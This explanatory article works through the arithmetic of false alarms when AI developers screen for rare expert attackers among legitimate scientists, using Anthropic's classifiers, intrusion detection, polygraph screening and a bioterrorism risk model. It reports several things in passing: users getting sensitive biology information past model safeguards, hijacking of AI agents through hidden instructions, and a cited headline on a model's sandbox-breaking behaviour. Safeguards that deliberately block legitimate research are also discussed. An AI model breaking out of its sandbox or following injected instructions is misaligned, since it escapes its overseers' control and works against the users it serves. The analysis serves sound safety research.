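# Finding rare expert attackers among many legitimate experts: the arithmetic of false alarms

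## What does it mean to flag an expert attacker, and how are the errors counted?

Misuse detection for AI models means finding the few users who want a model's help to cause serious harm. Developers rely heavily on automated filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers. The hardest users to find are expert attackers, who have professional training in a field such as virology or network security and want to build a weapon or attack computer systems. They are rare, and they share their vocabulary and most of their questions with legitimate experts, who work in the same field but have no harmful aim. A filter that stops expert attackers will therefore also stop some legitimate experts.

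Suppose two virologists with the same degree and similar laboratories use the same AI model. One develops vaccines at a university, and the other wants to make a virus more dangerous. Each pastes in the results of a failed experiment and asks what to try next. Both questions are competent and use the same professional language, and neither mentions a weapon. The model's developer can answer both, block both, or look for something outside the text that distinguishes the two users.

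### From a request to a ban

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The core of the filter is a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and not allowed. Staff first write rules for which content is in scope, meaning that the classifiers should stop it, and which is out of scope. They then turn the rules into training data and train the classifiers on them. In use, the classifiers check whether a user is asking for a task in scope and whether the model is producing a harmful answer. When a classifier fires, the request counts as flagged.

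The mildest consequence of a flag is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, does this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. A refusal leaves the user with no answer. A flag may also send the conversation to a human reviewer, who may ban the account after finding enough evidence of misuse.

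One case shows the steps from a blocked request to a ban. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The block held, but the application's content and its link to a military research institute worried Anthropic enough to open an investigation. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. They banned the associated accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

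Cyber misuse is detected in a similar way. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through a combination of automated safeguards and human investigations. Reviewers also need a record to read, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30 days of data retention as the default for safety monitoring.

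Mythos offers a way round the filter through verified access, meaning that the developer loosens safeguards for users whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI planned a similar split for its model Astra, with the most advanced cyber capabilities going first to a group of testers and then to defenders through an access programme.

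### Five measures from one table

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 professionals, 10 are attackers. A detector flags 9 of the attackers and 99 of the 990 people who mean no harm.

| | Attackers | Legitimate experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The measures that matter for such a detector all come out of this table:

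- The base rate is the share of the population that are attackers, before any test. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of attackers whom the test flags: 9 in 10, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-attackers whom the test flags: 99 in 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are attackers: 9 in 108, or about 8%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
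- The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the flag appears among attackers than among legitimate experts: 90% divided by 10%, which is 9.

The false-positive rate is the share of honest people who are flagged. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the false-positive rate is 10%, but 99 of the 108 flags, or 92%, are wrong.

The likelihood ratio gives a quick way to calculate precision from the base rate. Before the test, the odds that a given person is an attacker are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 9, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. That is one attacker in every twelve flagged people, the same 8% as before. The likelihood ratio is a property of the detector, so it stays at 9 if the 10 attackers are among 1,000,000 users instead of 1,000, but the starting odds become so low that the detector loses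 nearly all its precision.

Accuracy, the share of people the detector sorts correctly, is of little use here. The detector in the table sorts 900 of 1,000 people correctly. A detector that never flagged anybody would sort 990 correctly but catch no attackers.

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses a case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test produces one true positive and about ten false ones, so only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. The test's likelihood ratio is 100, about eleven times that of the detector in the table, but its precision is hardly any better because the disease is ten times rarer than the invented attackers.

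In practice, some cells of the table stay empty. The same article describes the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans. The software flagged 2,470 people as matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of the matches were wrong, which gives a precision of 7% and a false-positive rate of roughly 1.4%. The police could learn both rates by following up the flags, but they couldn't learn the recall that way, because flags don't reveal how many wanted people walked past the cameras unmatched. Likewise, an AI developer can't learn from its classifier's flags how many attackers the classifier misses.

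### Two things called a false positive

The table counts people, but classifier developers tend to count content. Anthropic defines false positives as cases where a classifier flags out-of-scope content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Both definitions describe a scope error, which is a flag on content outside the rule the developer trained the classifier to apply. An innocent-user flag, by contrast, is a flag on a person who means no harm, whether or not the content fell under the rule.

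A classifier can make no scope errors and still flag only innocent people. Suppose a rule puts all advanced virology in scope, and a classifier applies the rule perfectly. In one day, 400 virologists each send it a request. Of these requests, 300 concern advanced virology and 100 concern teaching schedules and travel budgets. The classifier flags the 300 and passes the 100. It has made no scope errors, and the developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of zero. But if none of the 400 virologists is an attacker, all 300 flagged requests came from innocent people.

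A scope error can also flag an attacker by chance. If an attacker asks what his cholesterol results mean and the classifier flags the question, that flag is still an error under the rule.

Even a careful document can switch between the two meanings of "false positive". Anthropic's post on Fable 5 says that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched the model, and so expected "a high number of false positives" among legitimate biology users. These blocks are hard to call errors of scope because the company intended them, so the phrase makes better sense if it refers to innocent people.

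A count of flags also differs from a count of people. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. That figure measures how much less often the classifier interrupts, and it would be the same whether the remaining blocks hit many scientists once each or a few scientists repeatedly. Accounts don't match people one to one either. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, one group of drone developers had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

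Counting flags on innocent users also requires knowing who is innocent. The Cardiff police could check by comparing a face with a photograph, but a developer has to judge a user's purpose, which is harder. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biology cases in which the company banned the accounts. It states that the people involved are working scientists and that Anthropic does not assert they intended harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside specialists about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told her that the pathogens are current public health threats and that studying them "is not suspicious on its own". To judge whether such work belongs to a weapons programme, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country runs such a programme.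 A second, anonymous expert found the cases consistent with legitimate researchers getting around a regional block to use the tools their American and European colleagues already use.

So nobody outside Anthropic, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell whether these five were attackers or honest researchers. Anthropic could still ban them for getting round its regional restrictions, which it could establish without knowing what the research was for. Sometimes even the researchers do not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons work, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

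### Safeguards against novices and safeguards against experts

Developers worried about novices before they worried about expert attackers. A novice lacks the training to make a dangerous agent, but might get from a model the knowledge that would otherwise take years of study. The System Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets a threshold for this case, called CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

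There is evidence that AI helps novices with biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several of the leading models of 2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The tasks involved only knowledge, planning or computation, so the study doesn't show what the same people could do in a laboratory.

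A safeguard against novices can use a fairly narrow rule. Novices need the basics of known weapons, and a developer can write a rule that covers that material without affecting most research. Anthropic says the safeguards on its older models mostly targeted content that might help novices recreate known bioweapons.

A narrow rule lets through an expert attacker, who already has the basics. In two of Anthropic's five cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins with Claude, and the classifier barely interfered. The company says this was by design, since the classifier was meant to keep known weapons out of novices' reach. Whatever those researchers intended, the classifier followed its rule. If they had been attackers, they would count as misses in a table of people, but not in a tally of in-scope content that got through.

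The System Card has a second threshold, CB-2, for help at this higher level. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, and the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same verdict on its successor. A model well below the threshold can still give trained people useful help. When biology experts tested Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios, their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Despite its verdict on CB-2, Anthropic chose to restrict dual-use research biology, meaning work that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

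Honest scientists also want a model to save them time and fill gaps. A safeguard that denies that help to an expert attacker has to cover the profession's daily work, because he is asking for help with the same work. Anthropic names virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, and concedes that this leaves the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields.

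The overlap is easier to picture in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a client's systems with the client's permission to find weak points before a criminal does. Security engineers do this for a living, so the classifier flags them whenever it works as intended.

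## Why do most flags fall on innocent people when attackers are rare?

Suppose 1,000,000 professionals use an AI model and 10 of them are attackers. A detector flags 99% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of how rare expert attackers really are.

On average the detector flags 9.9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent people, or about 10,000. Precision is therefore about 0.1%, which means the detector flags roughly 1,000 innocent people for each attacker.

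Most people guess a much higher figure because the detector is right about 99% of attackers and 99% of everyone else. They overlook how rare attackers are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The shortcut of multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates the probability of a cause given the evidence to the probability of the evidence given the cause. Write P(attacker | flag) for the probability that a person is an attacker, given that the detector has flagged them. Bayes' rule then gives two equations:

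P(attacker | flag) = P(flag | attacker) × P(attacker) ÷ P(flag)

P(innocent | flag) = P(flag | innocent) × P(innocent) ÷ P(flag)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(flag), the share of all users whom the detector flags. On the left this leaves the odds that a flagged person is an attacker. On the right it leaves P(attacker) ÷ P(innocent), which is the odds before the flag, multiplied by P(flag | attacker) ÷ P(flag | innocent), which is the likelihood ratio. In short:

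odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the million-user example, the odds that a person is an attacker are 10 to 999,990 before the flag, or 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, which is 99. The odds after the flag are therefore 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,010. The flag multiplies the odds by 99, but the person is still almost certainly innocent.

For a flagged person to be as likely an attacker as not, the likelihood ratio must be 99,999 to cancel the starting odds. With 99% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. The detector would then flag about 10 innocent people along with the 10 attackers. For nine in ten flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 900,000.

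The table gives the precision of a detector with 99% recall at other base rates and false-positive rates.

| Attackers in the population | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The same values recur along each diagonal because a tenfold drop in the base rate cancels a tenfold improvement in the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of the interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly interrupts 1% of the harmless ones, it stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless interactions, a precision of 47.6%. If attacks fall to 0.1% of interactions and the false-positive rate also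 falls to 0.1%, precision is almost unchanged at 47.4%.

Raising recall can't improve precision as much as lowering the false-positive rate can, because recall can't exceed 100%. In the million-user example, raising it from 99% to 100% catches 0.1 more attackers on average and leaves precision at 0.1%. Even a detector with 50% recall could at most double its likelihood ratio by catching every attacker. The false-positive rate can fall much further, and each halving doubles the likelihood ratio.

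A detector with poor recall can therefore have much better precision. Suppose a second detector catches only one attacker in ten but flags just 0.001% of innocent people. It flags 1 of the 10 attackers and 10 innocent people, so its precision is 9%, about ninety times that of the first detector. A low false-positive rate makes each flag more likely to be correct, but a developer who wants to stop attackers also needs high recall.

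### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers worked through this arithmetic in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when the activity looks like a break-in. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wanted to know how good such a system would have to be before anybody could rely on its alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that:

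- the site produces 1,000,000 log records a day;
- it experiences two attempted intrusions a day;
- each intrusion affects 10 records;
- one security officer, who probably has other duties too, responds to the alarms.

Intrusions thus account for 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of the alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, that share only falls to 58%.

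The false-positive rate has a much larger effect. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention long before precision fell that low. He concluded that false alarms set the limit on what intrusion detection can do, and that a useful system needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events. The million-user example gives nearly the same requirement because its base rate is half Axelsson's.

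In 2000 he published a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which compared this requirement with test results for real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or computer. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be genuine. A few other systems came close to the requirement, including the best of the signature detectors, which look for patterns of known attacks.

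Axelsson doubted that the good results would hold up in the field. The largest evaluation had used simulated traffic, and he suspected that its organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background, so that the detectors never faced unfamiliar harmless behaviour. He left open whether detectors could meet the standard, and thought that proving they could not would take as much further work as proving they could.

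### Counting queries or counting people

A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Axelsson counted events of 10 log records, and he acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a detector should see before it counts as having missed an intrusion. An AI developer can count queries, conversations, accounts or people, and the rate differs enormously depending on which is used.

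Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries, and a virologist sends it 1,000 harmless queries over a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that she is never flagged is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so she has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. If all the innocent people in the million-user example send as many harmless queries as she does, the classifier flags about 632,000 of them during the year.

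To flag only 1% of innocent users, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per query. To flag only 1 in 100,000 innocent users, the level that gave even odds earlier, it would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million per query.

The base rate also depends on whether we count users or queries. Suppose each of the million users sends 1,000 queries, and 20 of each attacker's queries are harmful. With 10 attackers, 200 of the billion queries are harmful, or 1 in 5 million, whereas 1 in 100,000 users is an attacker. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 198 correct flags and about a million false ones, so only 0.02% of its flags are correct.

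An attacker who sends 20 harmful queries does give the classifier 20 chances to catch him. If the classifier catches only half of harmful queries, and its errors are again independent, he gets all 20 past it about once in a million tries. Whether a developer can use this depends on how it combines the signals in a user's record.

But errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A virologist whose daily work resembles the prohibited material may get flagged every week, while a colleague who studies plant roots never does. In the extreme case, one user in 1,000 gets flagged on every query and nobody else ever does. The rate per query is still 0.1%, but the rate per user is also 0.1%, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. Fewer people get flagged, but those who do can hardly use the model.

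### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A developer can usually lower a detector's false-positive rate by raising its threshold, the score above which it flags someone, but this also lowers recall. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this trade-off for the lie detector tests that some federal agencies use to screen employees for spies.

The council's committee imagined a workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee considered this better than real polygraphs could achieve. It calculated the results at two thresholds. The precision figures in the last row are calculated from its counts.

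| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. At the second, it investigates about 20 loyal employees per spy caught, but eight of the ten spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly. The committee called this an unacceptable choice for screening employees at the US Department of Energy. It advised that if agencies did use the polygraph for screening, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be grounds for action against an employee.

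The odds form gives the same results. The first threshold flags 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees, a likelihood ratio of 5. The second flags 20% of spies and 0.39% of loyal employees, a ratio of about 51. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by these ratios puts the odds that someone who fails the test is a spy at about 1 to 200 for the first threshold and 1 to 20 for the second.

The committee also applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The odds of guilt start even, so after a failed test they are 5 to 1 or 51 to 1, depending on the threshold. This means 83% or 98% of the suspects who fail are guilty. At the same thresholds, the test is quite informative about suspects but nearly useless for picking out spies from a whole workforce.

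The National Research Council's "false positive index" is the number of innocent people who fail a polygraph test for each deceptive person it catches. The index is about 1,000 times higher when 1 in 1,000 of the people tested is deceptive than when half are. Making the test more accurate changes the index much less. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the council's report, compares tests at thresholds that catch half of the deceptive people. At those thresholds, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the false positive index to about a third of its value.

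Real spies may be rarer than 1 in 1,000. The committee mentioned one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history, though it allowed that others may have gone undetected. One in 100,000 is also the base rate in the million-user example. At that rate, the threshold that catches 80% of spies would flag about 20,000 loyal agents for each spy caught.

### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

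Researchers often report much better precision than these examples suggest, because their test sets contain many attacks. They include so many because, at one attack per 100,000 samples, they would need ten million samples to measure recall on just 100 attacks.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how many attacks the test set contains, since researchers measure recall on the attacks alone and the false-positive rate on the harmless samples alone. Precision does depend on it. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a large collection of phishing websites for testing detectors, gives the formula, with R for recall, r for the base rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

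precision = (R × r) ÷ (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

A reader who knows the two error rates can use this formula to recompute precision at any base rate.

The effect is large for detectors of hijacked AI agents. An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of these detectors. In test sets that contained both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

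In their own tests, one detector flagged 77.1% of the attacked sessions and 19.2% of the others. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, so the detector's precision was about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, with about 12 false alerts for each correct one. If 0.1% were attacks, precision would be 0.4%. The detector's accuracy index was 0.879, close to the figure the National Research Council assumed for its polygraph. This index does not change with the base rate.

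A study of insider threats shows that a respectable precision can mean little. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used language models to look for employees who steal data or sabotage systems. Their data were synthetic logs from a fictional organisation with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom had activity labelled malicious. The system classified windows of 10 log entries. On a test set of 4,410 malicious and 5,161 benign windows, the best configuration had a recall of 94.47% and a precision of 48.55%.

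The system caught about 4,166 malicious windows. If those were 48.55% of its flags, it must also have flagged about 4,415 benign windows, a false-positive rate of 86%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1. Malicious windows made up 46% of the test set, so flagging every window would have given a precision of 46%.

Now suppose 1 window in 1,000 is malicious. Among a million windows, the system would flag about 855,000 benign ones and 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones. Precision would drop from 48.55% to 0.11%, compared with 0.10% if the system flagged every window.

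On a second dataset, which simulated a long-running network intrusion, Alghamdi and colleagues reported a precision of 36.57% for their best configuration. Malicious windows made up 36.48% of that test set, so random flagging would have been about as precise, and they acknowledge that detection was no better than chance. They also warn that precision in either case would be lower on a mostly benign stream, and they make no claim about the false-positive rate in operation.

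The recomputed figure may be too pessimistic. All the benign windows in the first test set came from malicious employees, shortly before or after an attack, and ordinary employees' windows may be easier to recognize as benign. If the false-positive rate on ordinary windows were 1% instead of 86%, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 9%.

Correcting for the base rate isn't enough if the innocent people in deployment differ from those in the test set. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. Legitimate experts are the hard negatives of misuse detection, so a false-positive rate measured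 on the general public may greatly understate how often they are flagged.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar gap in filters that look for malicious instructions in prompts. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on held-out data, on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. They chose those prompts as a stress test, so a third is not an estimate of the error rate in normal use. However, for users who write such prompts, a false-positive rate of one third limits the likelihood ratio to 3, even if the detector catches every attack.

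A detector can raise no false alarms in a small test and still have a false-positive rate that is too high when attackers are rare. The best detector in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but they could conclude only that its false-positive rate was probably below 0.4%. If 1 in 100,000 users were an attacker, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 500 false flags for each attacker caught. The detector had also learned quirks of the way its training data was generated, and it did no better than chance on a second benchmark. As a rule of thumb, if a detector flags none of n harmless samples, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would have to run the detector on about 300,000 independent samples from legitimate experts and get no flags.

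## How rare are expert attackers among legitimate experts?

The million-user example assumes that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker. Nobody has measured the real figure. Estimating it requires the number of attackers and the number of people screened. In biology, the number of people screened is uncertain by about a factor of ten once we decide which biologists to include, and the number of attackers is uncertain by at least a factor of 100.

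### Trained attackers on record

Only a handful of trained experts are known or suspected to have taken part in biological attacks. During the First World War, Anton Dilger, a German-American doctor who specialised in tissue culture, grew anthrax and glanders bacteria in a basement near Washington to infect horses and mules bound for the Allied armies. In the 1990s, Seiichi Endo tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but harmed nobody. Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher, is the main suspect in the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though some still dispute his guilt.

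Other attackers had little relevant training. In 1984 a cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and a nurse was in charge of growing the bacteria. Counting every biological attack therefore overstates the number of expert attackers.

Public databases may also leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned, according to Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. For ricin, a poison made from castor beans, he found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that the true number of people intending to use it was above 10 a year, more than 30 times the public figure.

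### The GovAI model

Righetti wanted to know how much AI might raise the risk that one person, or a very small group, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model multiplies six parameters:

- A, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, which he puts at $10,000 to $100,000;
- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
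- O, the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles, such as the checks that companies run on DNA orders;
- R, the share who would try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of effort;
- E, the probability that a released virus causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths;
- D, the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory ("wet lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others.

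| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: would get past the obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

(Righetti's summary labels the figures for O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses them as the share who get through.)

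Multiplying A, L and O in each column and adding the results gives about 98,000 people who could make a virus. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations that drew each parameter from a range of plausible values, and got an estimate of 89,000, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. Hardly any of these people intend to attack. After including R, Righetti estimates about a 1% chance each year that someone with both the means and the intent makes an attempt, with an interval from 0.1% to 8%. With the last two parameters, 20% for E and 2.5 million deaths for D, this gives a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

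The base rate depends only on R, because a biologist who asks an AI model for help with a weapon is an attacker whether or not he would have succeeded. For people with wet-lab doctorates, R is 0.3 per million per year, or about 1 in 3 million. The 90% interval is 0.03 to 3 per million, or 1 in 33 million to 1 in 330,000.

Even that wide interval depends on how long someone must be willing to work on a weapon to count as an attacker. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about 32% would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. If we counted only people willing to spend a year, the central estimate would fall to about 1 in 40 million.

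### How much to trust the figure for intent

Righetti estimated R in four ways, and the results differ greatly. One estimate, based on past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could, is about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. Another, based on known plots to assassinate US presidents, which he thinks may be about as common as attempts at epidemic terrorism, is about 0.1 per million people. A third multiplies the number of people who hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity, by the share of extremists in other movements who turn violent. This gives at most 0.01 per million, but Righetti treats the estimate as a lower bound because many attackers have no clear ideology.

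The fourth approach was a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. They estimated the share of various groups that would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon meant to kill more than 10,000 people. For trained biologists, their answers implied about 1 in 100,000, with a range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million. The central figure happens to match the base rate in the million-user example.

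Righetti does not fully trust the survey. Two answers implied a rate of 1 in 1,000, which he considers absurd, so he uses the survey as an upper bound and gives more weight to the historical comparisons. He still accepts that biologists are more likely than other people to attempt an attack, since they know the option exists and have a better chance of success.

The historical record gives a rough check. Suppose 150,000 people with wet-lab training worked throughout the past 35 years, and Endo and Ivins were the only attackers among them. That is 2 attackers in 5.25 million person-years, or about 1 in 2.6 million per year. The true rate is probably higher, because the workforce used to be smaller and some attackers may have escaped notice. If the public record misses 29 of every 30, as some specialists believe it does for ricin, Righetti's 0.3 per million becomes 9 per million, or about 1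 in 110,000.

Righetti's model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. A developer would want to catch attackers in all these categories, so it should use a higher base rate than his. States could make the largest difference. If one weapons programme gave 30 scientists who knew its purpose access to a model with a million professional users, those 30 alone would make the base rate about 1 in 33,000. Most scientists in a programme may not know its purpose, as in the Soviet Biopreparat programme, and would not count as attackers here.

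### Counting the legitimate experts

The experts are easier to count than the attackers because universities keep records of degrees. Righetti based his estimate of 150,000 on the roughly 2,600 people who earn a wet-lab biology doctorate in the United States each year. He counted 16 years of graduates, because earlier classes were smaller and some older graduates have lost the relevant skills. He then assumed that 60% could afford the equipment and that the world has 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. The result is close to 100,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. His 90% interval is 40,000 to 400,000.

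Biologists who couldn't afford a laboratory may still use an AI model, so its developer has no reason to exclude them. Including them in the same calculation gives about 146,000 people before any adjustment for the private estimates.

Narrower and broader groups give very different totals. Righetti quotes US Senate testimony that American universities award 125 virology doctorates a year, about a third of the world's total. Over 20 years, that comes to about 7,500 virologists worldwide. For researchers in all fields, he cites UNESCO's figure of 1,300 per million people, which means more than 10 million worldwide.

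The choice of group can change the base rate more than any error in the counts. A single attacker could be 1 in 7,500 virologists or 1 in 10 million researchers. A developer that could reliably tell which users were virologists could screen them separately. It would still flag many innocent virologists, but it would avoid also flagging thousands of innocent physicists and economists.

These counts cover people worldwide, but a developer needs the number who use its model. The proportion of attackers among its users may also differ from that in the profession. If attackers were twice as likely as their honest colleagues to use a particular model, the base rate among its users would be about twice the rate in the profession. Attackers might equally avoid a model that records their conversations, which would lower the rate.

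### The 30-day sweep

An AI developer can see what its users ask, so its investigations might be a better source than degree counts. Anthropic reports that it recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Dividing "some" by 35 would not give a base rate, because the 35 are research efforts, and one effort may involve a single scientist or a whole laboratory. Dual-use potential is also a property of the work and, as in Anthropic's five published biology cases, it doesn't establish what the scientists want.

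Anthropic also looked only at institutions it already had reason to worry about, and attackers may be far more common there than among its users generally. Suppose that 1,000 of the million users in the example work for such institutions, and that 5 of the 10 attackers are among them. The base rate is then 1 in 200 in that group and about 1 in 200,000 among everyone else. Someone who investigated only the 1,000 and applied their rate to all million users would expect 5,000 attackers instead of 10.

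Selection of this kind can make a detector much more useful. Within the invented group of 1,000, the detector from the million-user example would catch about 5 attackers and flag about 10 innocent people, for a precision of 33%. But the other 5 attackers are outside the group, where a flagged person is less likely to be an attacker than in the full million.

### Why cyber is different

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks. Criminals can make money from them, carry them out from a desk, and try again after a failure. Victims also help to confirm what happened. Anthropic's report describes a group it links to Russian espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These users clearly meant harm.

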